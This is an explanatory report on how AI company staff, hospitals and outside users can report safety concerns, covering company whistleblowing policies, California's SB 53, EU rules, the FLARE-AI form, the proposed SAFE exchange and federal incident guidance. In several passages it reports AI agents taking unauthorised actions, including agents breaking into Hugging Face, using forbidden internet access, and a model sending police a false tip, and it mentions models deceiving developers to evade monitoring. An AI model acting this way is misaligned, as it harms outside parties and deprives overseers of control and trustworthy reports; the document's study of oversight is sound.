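In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to The Verge Today, they argued that whistleblower protections, which focus on illegal activity, were insufficient because most of the risks that worried them were unregulated. An employee could see a company take a serious risk with a model and have no illegal activity to report.

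The signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements that prevent people from criticising them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked for a culture of open criticism, and for no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed. They made the request about agreements because OpenAI had recently required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned, a policy it has since removed, according to The Information.

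### What the companies have put in writing

OpenAI has widened its channel since then. The AI safety entry in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) covered only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. The current version (OpenAI, 2026) covers any good-faith concern that the company's models or products could harm customers, third parties or society. It gives unsafe model behaviour and gaps in launch processes as examples, and encourages staff to speak up when something "feels off". That wording suits the tester who felt that a new model version was different but can't name a broken rule.

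OpenAI expects staff to raise such concerns in ordinary discussions first, because judging them takes a lot of context. If that fails, or if they are uncomfortable trying it, staff can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service that also takes anonymous reports. Compliance can send questions and replies to anonymous reporters through the same service, which makes it much easier to follow up vague reports.

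The next step depends on how OpenAI classifies the report. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For AI safety concerns, it sets no deadline. Compliance consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can then close the case or escalate it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The process suits a dispute about whether to launch, but the tester needs someone to examine the model, and there may be no decision to review yet.

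The policy covers contractors as well as employees. However, according to a footnote, outside workers should take conduct concerns to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees. This instruction does not apply to AI safety concerns, but a contract tester could easily miss the distinction and report a model's strange behavior to a staffing firm that has no access to the model.

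OpenAI counts deliberately isolating someone as retaliation, along with dismissal and demotion. Isolation is closer to what people fear than the other two, since the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed worried more about damaged relationships than about formal punishment. But OpenAI does not count "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who gets a poor review after reporting a concern may have trouble proving that it was retaliation.

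Anthropic publishes only part of its rules. Its public policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments that Anthropic says focuses on catastrophic risks. AIWI points out that the public policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other documents cover lawbreaking and unrelated misconduct. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful use, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel specifically for possible breaches of the scaling policy. The tester could post in the forum, but to use the anonymous channel she would apparently have to present her doubt about the model as a possible breach.

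In February 2026, Anthropic gave employees an informal way to ask about possible breaches, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The change is useful because some insiders have felt uncomfortable even asking how their company's procedure works.

Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own and relies on Google's code of conduct and internal rules. Its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) describe the deadlines most favorable to staff of any company: an acknowledgement within seven days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90. If the company misses them, staff may go to its leaders or to regulators. Google reported no changes in 2026. Outsiders cannot check these promises against the internal rules, and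 the institute's graders gave Google no credit for the seven-day deadline.

Meta is writing a separate procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. Reports will ultimately go to its internal governance function, Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk. They have the authority to act, but they may have made the decision an employee is worried about.

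| Company | What the public can read | AI concerns it accepts | Who receives them | Rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Any good-faith concern about harm | Compliance, with escalation to leaders or a board committee | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its scaling policy | Breaches; wider concerns under an internal policy | Not set out in full publicly | 5.7 |
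| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Credible safety concerns, even if no rule is broken | Several routes, including board members and an outside party | 5.6 |
| Meta | Summary in its code of conduct | Under the planned procedure, framework breaches and catastrophic risks | Governance function and two executives | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | Violations of law | Managers, lawyers or human resources | 1.0 |

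All five companies accept anonymous reports or plan to, though in its 2025 survey response xAI specified no technical measures to protect the sender. The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Under Alibaba's code of ethics, reports go to a compliance officer, and Mistral says it has a policy and an anonymous channel. Neither scored above 0.5.

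### How much the ratings show

The ratings in the table are out of ten. The Future of Life Institute bases them on 29 features, such as whether a policy protects former employees and whether reporters can appeal. It scores a feature zero when it finds no information about it.

Small differences between companies' ratings mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), from November, had given OpenAI the full ten points for the same feature. Changing the zero to ten would raise OpenAI's overall rating from 5.4 to 5.6, level with Google's.

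The trend is also hard to interpret. Meta's score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 between the two editions, but Meta answered the whistleblowing survey only for the second, so some of the rise may reflect Meta telling the Future of Life Institute more about rules it already had. In an earlier version from July 2025, which used a somewhat different scale, the institute scored ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, at 8.35, and no AI company scored above 3.56.

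A company with a good written policy can also pressure people to keep quiet. Meta received full marks for staff training and for listing the kinds of retaliation it forbids. Yet it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Current employees probably judge the risk of speaking up more by that case than by the code of conduct.

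None of the nine companies publishes figures on how well its channel works, and the institute scored all of them zero on this. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year, so confidentiality is not a good reason to publish nothing. Even a few figures would help, such as how many concerns were about a model's behaviour, how long first replies took, and how many concerns changed a release.

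AIWI notes that internal policies like these generally do not create rights that employees can enforce, particularly where a contract lets the company dismiss staff at will. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure cannot establish AIWI's suggestion that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, because most people try their own employer first and would make up most of the cases even if external reporting were just as dangerous.

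### California's anonymous channel

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, makes some protections compulsory. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must run an internal channel.

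It is unclear which companies SB 53 covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, published in late January 2026 by the legal research institute LawAI, counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that California and EU rules govern. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate which ones have crossed the compute threshold.

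The statute, which appears in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), requires a large developer to do the following:

- Provide a reasonable internal process through which a "covered employee" can report anonymously.
- Update the reporter every month on the status of the investigation and on any action taken.
- Share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

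All frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent notice or in writing each year.

The monthly update is the most useful of these duties for early warning. It requires the company to have a way to reach anonymous reporters, so a one-way suggestion box would not be enough. For the reports it covers, the law also sets a deadline, which OpenAI's policy does not do for safety concerns. Directors receive the reports and responses at least quarterly, so a compliance team cannot close all the difficult ones without the directors knowing.

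The channel is for employees who believe in good faith that they have information about a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

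- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act separately requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. LawAI lists four triggers. Three involve harm that has already happened: injury or property loss after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); harm from a catastrophic risk; and death or injury after a loss of control. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way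 that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Many serious concerns do not meet these thresholds. Suppose the tester's model helps nurses check drug doses, and she believes its tendency to accept false corrections could kill 200 patients a year. That is four times the number in the statute, but the deaths would occur in separate incidents, and bad medical advice is not on the list of dangerous conduct. Even if one patient had already died, the death would probably not be a critical safety incident. By contrast, a colleague who found that the same model could give expert help with a nerve agent could use the channel before anyone had been hurt.

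The tester might still qualify if her company had skipped a test that its published safety framework requires. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so she could report the skipped test as a violation, however few people were at risk. The missing check in the model's summary might be worth investigating for that reason.

### The case for a high threshold

An early draft of the bill, reproduced by LegiPlex (2025), let any employee use the channel but set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final act lowered the threshold to more than 50 and limited the channel to covered employees. Some industry groups had opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Information reports that AI companies have also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these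 could expose trade secrets.

The volume of reports is a better argument for a high threshold than secrecy is. If staff raised 1,000 vague concerns a year and each stayed open for three months with monthly updates, a company would have to send 3,000 updates a year. Its directors would receive 250 new concerns every quarter and could easily miss the few serious ones.

A low threshold could also invite misuse. In a lawsuit under the act, an employee must first show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Someone who expected to be dismissed for poor work might file a weak report to put that burden on the company. Workers at one of the railway sites came to treat reports in much the same way.

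However, these arguments justify a high threshold more strongly for some duties than for others. Each report costs a company money for monthly updates and directors' time, whereas protecting employees from retaliation costs an honest company little unless a dispute arises. California uses essentially the same danger test for both duties. Legislators could keep the current threshold for what directors must see but also protect employees who reasonably report smaller dangers. OpenAI already accepts such reports under its own policy, so a company can evidently run a broader channel than the law requires.

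### LawAI's criticisms

LawAI considers the act an improvement but finds several gaps. The statute's text supports LawAI's main criticisms.

Only covered employees can use the channel, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition is ambiguous. LawAI argues that it could include everyone who works on information security, or only a small team dealing with catastrophic risks. The statute preserves other employees' right to report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but that law doesn't protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. A customer support worker who notices a model helping someone plan an attack may therefore have weaker protection than a safety researcher who notices the same thing.

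A narrow definition also weakens anonymity. LawAI notes that a company could work out who sent a report if few people can use the channel, and that nothing explicitly stops it from trying. If only eight covered employees have tested a model, an anonymous report about that model has eight possible authors, and its details might narrow the list further.

Contractors are a larger gap, because the channel and its protections cover only employees. LawAI finds that California's general law also excludes contractors, although some long-term contractors might persuade a court to treat them as employees. The act also gives no protection from retaliation to outside organisations that evaluate models. It therefore leaves out many of the people an early warning channel most needs. OpenAI's policy does cover them, but only as a company promise.

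LawAI also points out that the standard for using the channel is lower than the standard for being protected. In separate parts, the statute requires only a good-faith belief to submit a report, but "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger to sue over retaliation. Suppose a tester reports her sincere belief that a model is hiding its abilities, and her employer identifies and dismisses her. If a court finds her reasons too weak, she might have no claim under this section, even though she used the channel properly.

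That gap should be narrow, because reasonable cause does not require her to be right, and LawAI itself calls the standard friendly to whistleblowers. But early concerns are the most likely to fall into it. A tester who only wonders whether something has changed may not meet even the good-faith standard, which requires her to believe that her information indicates a substantial danger.

Critics are right that the fine for violating these protections is small. California can fine an employer up to $10,000, which is 0.002% of the revenue that makes a developer "large", while other violations of the act carry penalties of up to $1 million. But the fine is probably not the main deterrent, because an employee who proves retaliation can also seek damages, which could be large if she lost valuable shares. Courts can also award her legal fees and order temporary relief while the case continues, and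 they must consider whether her treatment would discourage colleagues from speaking up.

LawAI is less convincing when it objects that the act guarantees neither anonymity nor confidentiality to people who report to the state. That is correct, but the incident-reporting section, also published by Counsel Stack, exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The Attorney General may still share these reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

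### Routes outside the company

A covered employee in California can report to the Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority without first trying the internal channel. But according to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from any member of the public, including contractors, but only about critical safety incidents. It must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

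New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but it does not create an internal channel for their staff. New York's existing labour law may help staff more. LawAI says this law is broader than California's general law because it covers contractors and protects reports of dangers as well as violations. It can apply when the danger is to a single person, so the tester worried about drug doses would have a much stronger case in New York.

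In the European Union, staff can report suspected breaches of the AI Act directly to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Its whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, accepts anonymous reports and lets the office ask follow-up questions. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, the EU's ban on retaliation for reporting AI Act violations began on 2 August 2026. For the roughly eight months before that, people using the tool had to rely on narrower protections, such as those for reports about product safety or personal data.

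The tool is still for reporting violations, so a hunch about a model may not qualify. But EU law covers more people than California law does. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy extends protection to former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers where EU law requires it. A contract tester in Dublin may therefore have better legal protection than one in San Francisco.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, and it is still pending. Ganz and Koch write in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026) that they were preparing amendments to the bill in July. They warn that existing statutes can exclude volunteers, even those well placed to notice a safety problem.

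Speaking to the press remains the riskiest route. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. EU law protects it only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure by the authorities to act in time. OpenAI (2026) states in a notice accompanying its policy that revealing trade secrets is still prohibited except in disclosures that the law protects. The United States therefore largely lacks the protection that the Right to Warn signatories requested for going public after other routes fail.

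### Group chats and resignations in 2026

Staff at several AI companies voiced their worries much more openly in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. They discussed the risks in office messaging channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to The Irish Times. Nine of the dozen employees interviewed described earlier gatherings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some researchers had set up groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

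Coxon described gradually losing confidence that companies could control models developing so quickly. The article does not mention a particular fault that he reported and managers ignored, so it does not show that the official channels failed. The companies' leaders already knew about the general danger. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company would slow down alongside its rivals, and four days after Coxon's announcement Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress.

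The obstacles to slowing down were competition with Chinese companies, planned share sales and the fear that an agreement between rivals would break antitrust law. A compliance team cannot resolve any of these. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its policy, which states that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. An employee who wants the whole company to pause needs to influence the decision through the board, collective pressure or the law.

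Some disputes combine a disagreement with a claim of retaliation. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotic feature in ChatGPT, citing sexual discrimination by the executive. A Google DeepMind engineer has claimed in a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel, and Google disputes the claim. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether either company punished dissent, but colleagues may conclude that it did and keep later concerns to themselves.

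There is also some evidence that researchers kept general worries about AI private for years. Connor Leahy, a director of the campaign group ControlAI, told the reporters that people had been scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. Leahy has a cause to promote, but his comment fits the surveys, in which people feared for their reputations as well as their jobs. If researchers did keep general worries private, some probably kept specific observations private too.

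Broken promises suit a reporting channel better. The coalition aims to enforce safety commitments, which fits SB 53, a law that protects employees who report that a large developer is not following its published framework. But companies can rewrite their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Once a company has removed a pledge, its staff can no longer report a breach of it. SB 53 requires the company to publish a justification for the change, so staff could report a failure to do so, but not the change itself.

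Exit interviews could help a company learn whether employees are failing to report concerns or are reporting them and being overruled. An independent interviewer could ask each departing employee whether they had a specific concern about a system, whether they reported it, and whether the people in charge already knew. If most had told their leaders and been overruled, a better form or hotline would change little. If many had concerns they never reported, the company would have good reason to examine its reporting channel.

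Companies should be cautious about treating staff group chats as a source of warnings. If managers searched the chats for hazards, staff would move their conversations elsewhere. Agreement in a chat is also weak corroboration, because the people there have read each other's messages. A safety team could instead invite anyone in the chat who has seen a particular problem to report it separately.

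## Channels for organisations and people who use AI systems

Most people who use AI at work do not work for the company that developed it, so they cannot use its staff channels. Suppose a hospital buys a tool from a vendor to draft reports on head scans, and the tool runs on a large developer's general-purpose model. After an update, a radiologist notices that the drafts leave out small bleeds more often than before. She sees the bleeds herself and corrects each draft, so no patient is harmed. The fault may be in the model, which only the developer can change, but she has no contact with the developer.

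### From the ward to the developer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that shows who could carry her concern further. A radiologist corrects single reports as they appear. Developers look at results across many cases, and retrain the system if it has drifted. A compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts, and can use patients' reports to demand retraining. The paper suggests that this officer could also monitor communication between frontline operators and developers. Hospitals could easily leave that job unassigned, since it belongs to neither the doctors nor the engineers.

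Her concern can stop at any point along the way.

| Step | What can stop the concern | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist to hospital | Correcting the draft solves her immediate problem | A button in the tool that flags a correction |
| Within the hospital | Safety staff see one missed bleed at a time | Comparing corrections before and after each update |
| Hospital to vendor | Nobody knows which version produced the draft | A tool that records its own version |
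| Vendor to developer | The vendor works around the fault and tells no one | A contract that makes the vendor pass on faults in the model |
| Developer to other users | The developer does not know who uses the model for scans | Notices that vendors must forward to their customers |

Even a diligent hospital may be too small to recognise the pattern. Suppose its radiologists normally correct two missed bleeds a month, and the update doubles that to four. Even without the update, four or more would occur by chance in about one month in seven, so a safety officer could reasonably dismiss the increase. If 25 hospitals pooled their figures, the monthly total would rise from about 50 to about 100, which would almost never happen by chance. The vendor could be the first to see this rise, but only if hospitals send it their corrections.

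Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk AI systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, pass information back to the provider. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system. After a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

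The duty to report a risk is useful for early warning because it applies before anyone has been hurt. But the hospital also has to switch the tool off, which gives its managers a reason to decide that a few missed bleeds do not yet amount to a risk. Article 26 does not specify how the radiologist should report missed bleeds to her managers.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for regulated products. On either timetable, the duties do not yet apply to a hospital whose AI tool counts as a medical device.

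In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published voluntary guidance for American hospitals with seven recommendations on using AI responsibly. One is that hospitals confidentially report AI safety events to independent bodies, with identifying details removed, so that other hospitals can learn from them. The two groups suggest existing routes such as patient safety organisations, which collect and analyse hospitals' reports. Using these routes saves hospitals from setting up a new system, but AI reporting would then have the same gaps as existing reporting. Hospitals already fail to record many harmful events, and reports about medical software often lack the detail needed to tell whether AI played a part.

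The guidance also concerns safety events, and the radiologist may not think of a mistake she caught as an event. A hospital could make reporting easier by counting corrections automatically and asking staff only about the ones that surprised them.

### One report for several recipients

Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI in 2026 to help reports get more directly from people who find flaws in AI systems to people who can fix them. Anyone can use its web form to report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system. Many flaws affect several companies' models. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

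The reporting forms in the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed range from seven fields to 53, and only three of the systems accept anonymous reports. Most ask for the model's name but not for other details that developers need. A report that names only Claude, for instance, doesn't show whether the person used it through Anthropic's website or another company's product, or which version and mode they used.

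FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A "yes" to the question about abuse material stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The other two answers determine which later questions appear. The radiologist would presumably answer "no" to all three and file a hazard report.

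Reporters must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. The core fields cover details such as the system involved, what happened and its effects. Optional fields cover steps to reproduce the problem, a session identifier that lets the developer find the right log, and any plans to publish. Contact details are also optional.

The form has separate questions about severity for individuals and for society. Academics whom the team consulted had pointed out that a problem such as sycophancy can look minor to one person but be serious across a population. These questions should help people report subtle problems, because a user who was not harmed can still explain why the fault matters. However, the academics doubted that reporters could know whether training data or hidden instructions had caused a fault, and questions about causes may lead to confident guesses.

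At the end, the software turns the answers into a structured file that other organisations' systems can read. It uses the model and type of flaw to suggest recipients, such as developers, security agencies and incident databases, and the reporter chooses among them. She can also download the file and send it herself. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which protects her privacy and gives attackers no central store of unfixed flaws to steal. Without copies, however, FLARE-AI cannot detect when several people report the same flaw, so recipients have to identify the duplicates.

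### Who receives the reports

The routing is the most ambitious and least complete part of the project. Several organisations that advised on the design agreed to connect to it, but when the demonstration site opened on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues wrote that it delivered reports to only a few organisations, which they did not name.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* identifies one recipient for reports, the university's CERT Coordination Center, which has long helped companies deal with software vulnerabilities. Its specialists review reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products. They can also publish a notice telling users about the flaw. The centre could therefore warn everyone else who relies on the same model about a fault found in one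 hospital's tool. But its expertise is in security, and it might not know how to assess a report that a tool misses small bleeds.

Testing so far has covered only the form. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and identified confusing terms and questions that needed an "unknown" option. The team then fixed these problems. It has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads more people to report or helps recipients respond faster, and lists both as future research. None of the 32 organisations was a hospital, so it is unclear how well the form would suit a radiologist filling it in between patients.

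If FLARE-AI does make reporting much easier, recipients may struggle to keep up with the reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight (*You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, 2026) that such schemes have to manage a flood of submissions, many of them not serious, and need credible organisations behind them.

Bug bounty platforms, which pay people to find security flaws, already have this problem. Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* describes how AI has helped researchers find more real flaws but also produced many invalid and duplicate reports. One platform, HackenProof, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in the previous December. It now lets AI handle 70% of them without human involvement. The team behind Firedancer, cryptocurrency software, requires researchers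 to destroy one Solana token for each report they want considered for a reward.

Another platform, HackerOne, began requiring researchers to verify their identities before submitting reports. Anthropic's reporting form runs on HackerOne and was one of the three that accepted anonymous reports when Longpre and colleagues surveyed them. If the identity check applies to that form, reports sent through it can no longer be anonymous and can at most be confidential. Checks and fees deter people who send worthless reports in bulk, but also people such as a nurse who has a single sincere concern and expects no reward. A channel for early warnings would do better to limit how many reports each person can send.

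Security researchers suggested that FLARE-AI detect reports with the same meaning, since reports of small variations on one flaw could overwhelm recipients. For early warning, independent duplicates are useful corroboration, so software should group and count them instead of deleting them. Reports that the same AI tool wrote for different people are much weaker corroboration.

Public money could provide the credible backing that Chowdhury considers necessary. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a central body to receive reports and send them to everyone involved in fixing a flaw, such as data providers and system developers. Knight reports that a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would require NIST to develop standards for reporting AI flaws and to run a central database of those flaws. The bill's sponsors are Representatives Deborah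 Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer.

### An exchange between companies

In August 2026, a month after FLARE-AI's launch, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed system for organisations. Its drafters work for members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations. Nvidia, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike were among the employers represented.

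According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft invites developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Members would have to report an AI system that broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information or kept probing a live target after the company operating the AI suspected it lacked permission. They would also report certain near misses. Intent would not matter, so a company whose agent attacked a real system after mistaking it for a simulation would still have to report the attack.

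The draft sets these deadlines:

| When | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the affected organisations |
| Within 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Within four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publishes preliminary facts, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
| Within 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

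These deadlines would help most when a company recognises an incident but delays telling anyone. They would have made little difference after the Hugging Face break-in, where most of the delay came before OpenAI realised what its agents had done.

Members would also keep evidence, including prompts, credentials and a record of each action the agent took. Justin Boitano, a vice-president at Nvidia, compares the software that surrounds an agent and records its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. Such records are an advantage over aviation's confidential reports, most of which are one person's account. SAFE's reviews would cover the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, monitoring, suppliers and the people who run it. SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies and could publish tests, detection rules and safer configurations.

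A recorder captures what the agent did but not what an engineer noticed and dismissed. Reviewers who want to know why nobody acted on an early sign will have to interview staff, who need to be able to answer honestly.

The draft offers members no legal protection for what they disclose. The alliance expects companies to take part anyway, because security teams already share information about attacks. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But companies that share this information are usually the victims of the attacks, whereas under SAFE a company might have to admit that its own agent attacked somebody else.

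Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance. The draft was a request for comments, so its deadlines were not yet binding.

### Organisations and individuals

Accascina, the pilot who reported his own airspace mistake to NASA, objects in CircleID that SAFE has no neutral public body like NASA. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation had already addressed part of this concern by proposing independent governance that no single vendor controls. However, such governance could still depend on the industry as a whole, and a former employee might doubt that a coalition of technology companies would keep her name from her next employer.

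Accascina expects that by the end of a trial period the founding members will have settled what counts as an incident and what evidence matters, and that their priorities will become permanent. He compares this with the management of internet addresses. By his account, American institutions set up that system, and it took about 20 years to gain international legitimacy. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help define SAFE's categories and distribute its lessons, but he does not want governments to run SAFE or read its confidential reports.

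He proposes keeping reports confidential and making their lessons public, with exceptions that are narrow, documented and time-limited. The company whose system failed could correct errors but would not decide alone whether publication was safe. This rule would help hospitals, most of which will never join an AI security exchange.

SAFE also differs from aviation's system in who reports. A mechanic can write to NASA even if her airline objects. SAFE's members would mostly be organisations, so an employee's observation would reach the exchange only if her managers heard about it and decided to send it. If staff told their employers about 40% of near misses and employers passed on half of those, SAFE would receive 20% of all near misses, and the missing reports would include those that managers preferred not to hear about.

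SAFE could accept reports directly from members' employees, but confidentiality agreements might prevent those employees from reporting. Members would need to waive those agreements for reports to SAFE and promise not to punish employees who report. That would be closer to the airline programmes in which the employer is a party to the programme's agreement.

Leading AI developers already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's workshop slides, the forum shares three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its categories suit dangers that developers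 already recognise. Most of what a hospital notices would not fit them, and a tester's sense that a model has changed may not either.

### The October 2026 federal guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and evaluate advanced AI agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order directed federal agencies to do so, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

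The agencies provide definitions that earlier proposals lacked. According to the National Law Review's summary, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operating company's policies, controls or security measures. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. "Uninstructed" means that neither the company nor an attacker directed the agent to act.

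These definitions can include events that hurt nobody. The message board and forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 would probably count as a control incident, since the agents had broken the company's rules, or at least as a near miss. A company using the definitions would have had a reason to record both before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

Other faults would not count as control incidents. A model that accepts false corrections gives worse answers without exceeding its instructions. An agent that leaks a hospital's records because an attacker hid commands in an email has followed the attacker's instructions, so the agencies would exclude that leak too. The exclusion makes sense for studying agents that depart from their tasks by themselves, but it is awkward for frontline reporting, because the person who sees the leak cannot tell whether the agent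 or an attacker caused it. Staff should be able to report first and leave the classification to investigators.

The preparation practices include inbound reporting channels, which could let outsiders tell a company that its agent seems to be doing something wrong. This matters because the victims may notice first. The TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions, disclosed by four leading laboratories between July and October 2026. About half affected an outside party. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Mitiga may gain business from alarm about such incidents, but the delays strengthen the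 case for a standing contact at every laboratory. The article's main complaint is that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and gave little help to the organisations that the laboratories' agents might harm.

Once a company has met its legal reporting duties, the agencies ask it to voluntarily share further details of incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre and the NSA's. They want these reports to explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. NIST sets standards and does not punish companies, so its role is closer than SAFE's to the one NASA plays in aviation. The NSA is a less obvious choice, because some companies and many of their foreign customers may hesitate to send details to an intelligence agency.

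The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. It also relies on companies to submit reports, so it gives an employee no way to report a concern when her manager disagrees with her.

The radiologist's concern shows how unevenly the new routes cover people who use AI.

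| Route | Who reports | Would it take her concern? |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Yes, but it might not reach the vendor or developer |
| SAFE (draft) | Mostly organisations | Probably not, because the draft focuses on security |
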